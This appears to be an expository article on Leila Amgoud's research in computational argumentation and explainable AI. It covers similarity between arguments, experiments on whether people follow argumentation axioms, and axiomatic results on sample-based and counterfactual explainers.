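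Amgoud and David also proposed axioms for measures of similarity between arguments. One is that every argument must be fully similar to itself, and another is that A must be as similar to B as B is to A. Superfluous information in a premise can distort the comparison. For example, someone might support the claim that the road is flooded with the premise that the road is flooded and the bridge is closed, although the claim doesn't need the part about the bridge. In 2021 they therefore split premises into separate clauses, left out the unneeded ones, and compared the resulting "compiled" arguments.

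The other task is to correct the semantics. IRIT lists a 2020 paper by Amgoud and David on an adjustment function, which reduces the strengths of similar attackers before the semantics combines them. A 2021 paper sets out a general framework for gradual semantics that make such adjustments.

David has since extended the measures to first-order logic, which can describe objects and the relations between them. In *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments*, David, Delobelle and Mailly (2026) dropped the earlier principle that renaming symbols must not affect similarity, because they wanted "house" to be closer to "apartment" than to "banana". They used language models to judge how similar words are. They set the importance of each word by hand in their examples, and have yet to evaluate the step that translates ordinary text into logic.

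Amgoud returned to the similarity between arguments in a 2025 paper at JELIA, a European conference on logic in AI, and in an invited talk at a Toulouse workshop on online debates. People in such debates often make the same point in different words. The talk compared how extension semantics and gradual semantics handle or overlook similar arguments.

The workshop almost certainly took place in April 2026. Its booklet, *Workshop on Argumentation and Online Debates*, edited by David, Delobelle and colleagues, gives the dates as 8–10 April 2025. But the programme runs from Wednesday to Friday, which matches those dates in 2026 and not in 2025. The workshop was also the final meeting of the AGGREEY project, which ran from 2023 to 2026 according to CRIL. The booklet has at least one other mistake, since it repeats Amgoud's abstract under another speaker's name.

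### Do people judge arguments this way?

Amgoud and her colleagues defended their axioms with examples and proofs. *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, 2026) reports two experiments that tested some of these axioms on people. The first appears to be the experiment already described in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022).

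The researchers recruited 98 master's students in Belgrade, 91 of them women, who had no background in computer science or argumentation. After a short tutorial, each student completed 16 tasks, reading two to four arguments at a time and rating each argument from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). They randomly assigned 57 students to see a graph of the attacks beside the text and 41 to see only the text. The paper's tables swap the two group sizes, but its percentages match only the sizes given here.

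| Principle | Compliance, text only | Compliance, text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: adding unrelated arguments leaves the ranking unchanged | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity within tasks: arguments in equivalent positions get equal ratings | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Anonymity between tasks: graphs of the same shape get the same ranking, whatever the topic | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| Void precedence: unattacked arguments rank above attacked ones | 47.3% | 73.0% |
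| Maximality: unattacked arguments get the top rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |

The group with graphs did better on all 44 items analyzed, and the difference was statistically significant on 27. Within that group, students who did well on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers tended to follow the principles more closely (correlation 0.34). This suggests that some departures from the principles were mistakes that the students might have corrected on reflection.

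The results for void precedence give some support to gradual semantics over extensions. In one task, John and Pierre disagree about how many sets a tennis match should have, Gerhard attacks John's view, and Ichiro makes an unrelated point about money for young players. Dung's semantics accept Pierre's argument along with Gerhard's and Ichiro's, because Gerhard's argument defends it. Void precedence ranks Pierre's argument below the other two because John's argument still attacks it. Among students who saw the graph, 68.4% rated both unattacked arguments above John's and Pierre's, compared with 41.5% of those who saw only the text.

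The low scores for Maximality are weaker evidence against the axioms than they look. Vesic and colleagues suggest that students drew on their own beliefs and doubted some arguments that no other argument in the task attacked. The 2016 version of the axiom assumes that all arguments start at full strength, but the students did not see them that way. In a weighted framework, an unattacked argument only has to keep its initial weight, so a rating of 3 out of 4 may be reasonable. Differences in initial weight could also explain some of the failures of Anonymity.

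Some students may also have pictured a different graph from the researchers'. In the control questions, which asked them to match a text to one of three graphs, they chose correctly only about 75% of the time. A student who read the attacks differently could break a principle on the researchers' graph while following it on the graph they had pictured.

The second experiment only partly replicated the first. Graphs again helped participants with the original principles, but not with new ones. Participants who had not been shown a graph did better when they drew one themselves, and a brief tutorial improved performance on several principles.

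Participants had particular trouble with simple reinstatement, a principle about arguments that another argument defends. Teovanović and colleagues concluded that people's idea of defence differs markedly from researchers'. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) had also found that graphs did not significantly improve compliance with reinstatement. These findings are a problem for both families of semantics, because Dung's semantics and all three weighted rules let a defender restore at least some of an argument's strength.

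The axioms are meant to describe how people ought to evaluate arguments, and people can reason badly, so neither result can settle what the axioms should be. The 2022 experiment also doesn't help to choose between the three weighted rules, because each rule satisfies every principle in the table when all weights are 1. To distinguish the rules, researchers would have to ask people about cases like x and y, where one argument has a single strong attacker and the other has two weaker ones.

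## Why did she turn to explaining AI systems, and what has come of it?

Amgoud moved into explainable AI in 2019, when the new Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI) gave her a research chair on the subject. ANITI specialises in "hybrid AI", which combines machine learning with symbolic or mathematical models that can reason logically, so it had an obvious use for an expert in argumentation.

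Explaining AI systems was also close to her earlier work, because an explanation of a decision has the form of an argument, with the facts of the case as premises and the decision as the claim. In her 2009 model with Prade, decision makers could explain a choice by the arguments that had survived counterarguments. A neural network, however, gives only its output, so the reasons must be found separately.

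### The first ANITI chair

The chair ran from 2019 to 2023, and Amgoud shared it with two IRIT colleagues: Emiliano Lorini, a CNRS logician, and Philippe Muller, who works on natural language processing. According to ANITI, the chair's aim was to use logic and argumentation to explain and improve the predictions of machine-learning models. It covered both "white boxes", such as decision trees, whose reasoning people can inspect, and opaque "black boxes", such as deep neural networks. The chair came under three of the institute's programmes, including "Acceptable AI", which Amgoud headed until 2021.

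*Empowering Data-driven AI by Argumentation and Persuasion*, the closing slides by Amgoud, Lorini and colleagues, reports 12 journal articles and 53 conference papers. Some of this work developed modal logics, which deal with possibility and necessity, to describe what a user can know about a classifier from partial information. Amgoud also worked with Nadia Abchiche and Farida Zehraoui on using argumentation to combine the predictions of several classifiers. ANITI reports that the combined system competed with existing methods in a healthcare experiment.

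### Axioms for explanations

In her part of the project, Amgoud used the same method she had used for argument strength. She stated the properties an explainer should have, then worked out which explainers have them. She and Ben-Naim began with ten axioms in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022).

In one example, Amgoud and Ben-Naim describe a college that admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and meet at least one of three conditions: they have applied before, have work experience or have good grades. Passing the exam and having good grades is a sufficient reason for admission, because everyone with both gets in. Passing the exam is a necessary reason, because nobody gets in without it. They call a feature value "core" to a class if every input in that class has it. No value is core to rejection, since some rejected applicants failed the exam and others passed it but met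 none of the three conditions.

They also proved a representation theorem. Exactly one explainer satisfies the following four axioms, and it returns all the minimal sufficient reasons for a class:

- Feasibility: each explanation fits at least one input in the class.
- Representativity: each input in the class fits at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility: no explanation contains anything unnecessary.
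- Coherence: explanations of different classes never fit the same input.

### What goes wrong with a sample

The theorem assumes that the explainer can check every possible input. Thirty yes/no features give more than a billion possible inputs, so explainers for black boxes usually work from a sample. LIME and Anchors, two popular explainers, sample inputs similar to the one they are explaining.

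Amgoud illustrated the danger in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (2021), using a classifier that predicts whether someone will go hiking. The classifier has four yes/no features: vacation, concert, meeting and exhibition. The sample contains seven of the 16 possible inputs. In the sample, everyone on vacation has no meeting and goes hiking, while everyone else has a meeting and doesn't go hiking.

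In this sample, "not on vacation" is a sufficient reason for one person staying at home, and "no meeting" for another going hiking. But the two explanations give opposite predictions for someone who is not on vacation and has no meeting. At least one of them is wrong, and the sample is not enough to tell which.

In *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (2023), Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier proved that no explainer taking minimal sufficient reasons from a sample can satisfy both Coherence and Success, the axiom that every decision gets an explanation.

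They used argumentation to restore Coherence. Each argument consists of a minimal set of feature values and, as its claim, the class that always goes with them in the sample. Two arguments attack each other if their values are compatible but their classes differ. The explainer computes the stable extensions, selects some, and keeps only the arguments that all the selected extensions share.

They tested the method on five datasets small enough to list every possible input:

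| | Census income | Diabetes | Lending | Titanic | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked arguments, using 50% of all inputs | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 0.04% |
| Unattacked arguments, using 94% of all inputs | 50% | 60% | 67% | 51% | 39% |
| Inputs explained, keeping all extensions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inputs explained, keeping the extensions with the most arguments | 40% | 60% | 48% | 43% | 48% |
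| Inputs explained, keeping the extensions that cover the most inputs | 14% | 36% | 42% | 81% | 96% |

Even with half of all possible inputs, almost every argument conflicted with another. The new selection rules explained far more decisions than the cautious rule of keeping all extensions, which Amgoud had proposed in 2021, but still left many unexplained.

Amgoud and colleagues call the surviving explanations correct. That is too strong, because explanations can be coherent, meaning they don't contradict each other, and still be false. In the hiking example, one extension explains everything by vacations and another explains everything by meetings. Both are coherent and cover the whole sample, but they disagree about the person at work with no meeting, so they cannot both be right.

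### Giving up short explanations, with Martin Cooper

Martin Cooper, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse and IRIT, had studied how hard it is to compute explanations. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024), Amgoud, Cooper and Salim Debbaoui satisfied both Success and Coherence by giving up Irreducibility instead, so explanations may contain unnecessary information. They argued that the legal right to an explanation favours Success, and that the need to avoid errors favours Coherence.

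Coherent explanations can require many more features. In the dataset they used, which describes 101 zoo animals by 16 features, "gives milk" is enough to identify a mammal and "has feathers" is enough to identify a bird. These two explanations are incoherent together, because nothing in the data rules out a feathered animal that gives milk. One of their coherent explainers, which keeps only explanations that conflict with no other, needed 14 of the 16 features to explain why an antelope is a mammal.

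Another trains a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on the whole sample, and then explains the tree. Its explanation was "gives milk" for the antelope and "has feathers and gives no milk" for a crow. These explanations are short and coherent, but the tree may disagree with the classifier outside the sample, so they may not be the real reasons for the classifier's output.

Explanations can also multiply when features depend on one another. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2023) give the example of a classifier that accepts all women. "She is pregnant" is then a sufficient reason for accepting someone, but it adds nothing to "she is a woman". They propose keeping only the explanations that cover the most inputs. This makes explanations harder to compute from the full set of inputs. Working from a sample is much faster but loses Coherence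 again.

### Five kinds of counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation describes how a decision could have been different. Most explainers produce one by looking for the most similar input that gets another decision. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) asked what other kinds of counterfactual explanation there could be. They posted the paper in February 2026 and published it in May at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

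They proposed nine axioms, taking Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness from the 2022 paper. In the table, x is the input, κ(x) is the classifier's decision on it, L(x) is the set of explanations the explainer returns, and E is any one of them.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every decision gets an explanation | L(x) ≠ ∅ |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty | ∅ ∉ L(x) |
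| Equivalence | Inputs with the same decision get the same explanations | If κ(x) = κ(x′), then L(x) = L(x′) |
| Feasibility | The explanation is part of the input | E ⊆ x |
| Coreness | The explanation contains only core values of the class | E ⊆ Core(κ(x)) |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing all the values in E, and no others, always changes the decision | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every y with x \ y = E |
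| Novelty | The explanation shares no value with the input | E ∩ x = ∅ |
| Strong Validity | No input that contains E gets the same decision | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every y ⊇ E |
| Weak Validity | Putting the values of E into x changes the decision | κ(x with E put in) ≠ κ(x) |

Their main example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

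| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

This example shows that Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness are incompatible. Suppose the classifier chooses the mountain on a mild day for a friend who likes climbing, and also on a freezing day for a friend who likes skiing. The two cases have no value in common, so the mountain has no core values. Coreness therefore allows only the empty explanation, which Non-Triviality forbids. That leaves no explanation, but Success requires one.

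An explainer can satisfy any two of the three. It can return the empty explanation every time, return the whole input every time, or explain only the beach, whose core value is "hot".

Amgoud and Cooper list seven incompatible sets of axioms in all:

- Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Success, Novelty and Strong Validity
- Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
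- Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Some of these conflicts follow directly from the definitions. For instance, Feasibility requires an explanation to be part of the input and Novelty requires it to share nothing with the input, so only the empty explanation satisfies both. Other conflicts depend on the classifier. For example, a lamp might be on when exactly one of its two switches is up. If the first switch is down and the second is up, Novelty allows an explanation to mention only "first up" and "second down". But the lamp is also on when the first switch is up and the second is down, so no such explanation satisfies Strong Validity.

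Each of the seven sets includes Success, because without it an explainer could satisfy the other eight axioms by never returning anything. Amgoud and Cooper proved that every combination of axioms is possible unless it contains one of these sets or breaks one of a few implications between axioms, such as Coreness implying Feasibility.

Their representation theorems identify five types of explanation. An explainer satisfies the axioms shown for a type exactly when everything it returns is of that type. The last column gives examples for the mild day with the friend who likes climbing.

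| Type | Axioms | Always exists? | Why the mountain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | No | None |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | No | "If it had not been mild" |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | Yes | "If it had been mild and she had liked skiing" |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | No | "If she had liked reading" |
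| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | Yes | "If it had been freezing" |

Global reasons concern a whole class, while the other three types concern a single input. Sceptical and credulous sufficient reasons differ in how much they guarantee. The classifier never chooses the mountain for a friend who likes reading. It chooses the mountain on some freezing days, but not when the friend likes climbing.

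Amgoud and Cooper showed that nearly all existing counterfactual explainers return credulous sufficient reasons, and differ mainly in how they measure similarity between inputs. They present sceptical necessary reasons, global sufficient reasons and sceptical sufficient reasons as new, but Amgoud had already defined minimal global sufficient reasons in her 2021 talk, where she called them arguments "con" a class.

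They conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem to suit people best, since research in cognitive science shows that people prefer short explanations. But necessary reasons are often missing when people most want an explanation. Suppose a bank refuses Alice a loan because she earns $20,000, and would accept her at $35,000 but also refuse her at $10,000. Her income is not a necessary reason, because changing it does not guarantee a different decision. The credulous reason, "if you had earned $35,000", exists and is more useful to her.

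The theory also applies only when every feature has a finite number of values, so a continuous quantity such as income has to be divided into bands. Even when all the features are yes/no and the classifier is a known logical formula, finding an explanation is NP-hard for four of the five types, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The exception is the sceptical sufficient reason, for which it is enough to reverse every feature and check whether the decision changes. Amgoud and Cooper report no tests with users or on large language models, and the 2023 experiments used only small tables of data.

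João Marques-Silva, a leading researcher on logic-based explanation and a co-author of Cooper's, also works with minimal sufficient reasons. He concentrates on computing them for particular kinds of model with automated reasoning tools, whereas Amgoud starts from the axioms and asks which explainers are possible. She and Cooper say that the necessary reasons in a paper he co-wrote are sometimes "of no use to a human user" because they do not identify which change would work, though they do show which features to change.

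### HuCAD and language models

Amgoud's later ANITI project, HuCAD ("Human centered AI for Argument-based Deliberation"), is again about arguments between people. UT Capitole leads it. Her home page lists her as the principal investigator of an ANITI chair on argumentation, which could mean this project or the first chair.

HuCAD aims to help people deliberate by finding relevant arguments on the web and producing a structured summary of the main ones, according to CNRS's job notice *CDD Researcher (M/F) in Large Language Models (LLMs) for natural language argumentation* (2025). The November 2025 notice offered a 12-month post from February 2026 to build "axiomatically grounded" argumentation systems based on language models. It gave two reasons for the work: language models could produce arguments that contradicted one another, and there was no objective way to judge the arguments' quality.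 Amgoud's semantics could help with both problems, although the notice does not name her.

### What has she said about AI risk and regulation?

Amgoud's public remarks on AI are mostly about trust. In her 2021 talk, she said the purposes of explaining a classifier were to give users feedback, improve their trust in its decisions and improve its results. She and Cooper wrote in 2026 that explanation is critical to trust. No one has tested whether their explanations would increase trust, and a false but convincing explanation could increase it without good reason.

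The HuCAD project's page on the UT Capitole site describes AI as bringing many risks that are hard to foresee, and calls regulating and auditing it an unprecedented scientific challenge. In her own papers and talks on explanation, Amgoud takes no position on catastrophic risk, and her only position on AI policy is the appeal to a right to an explanation.
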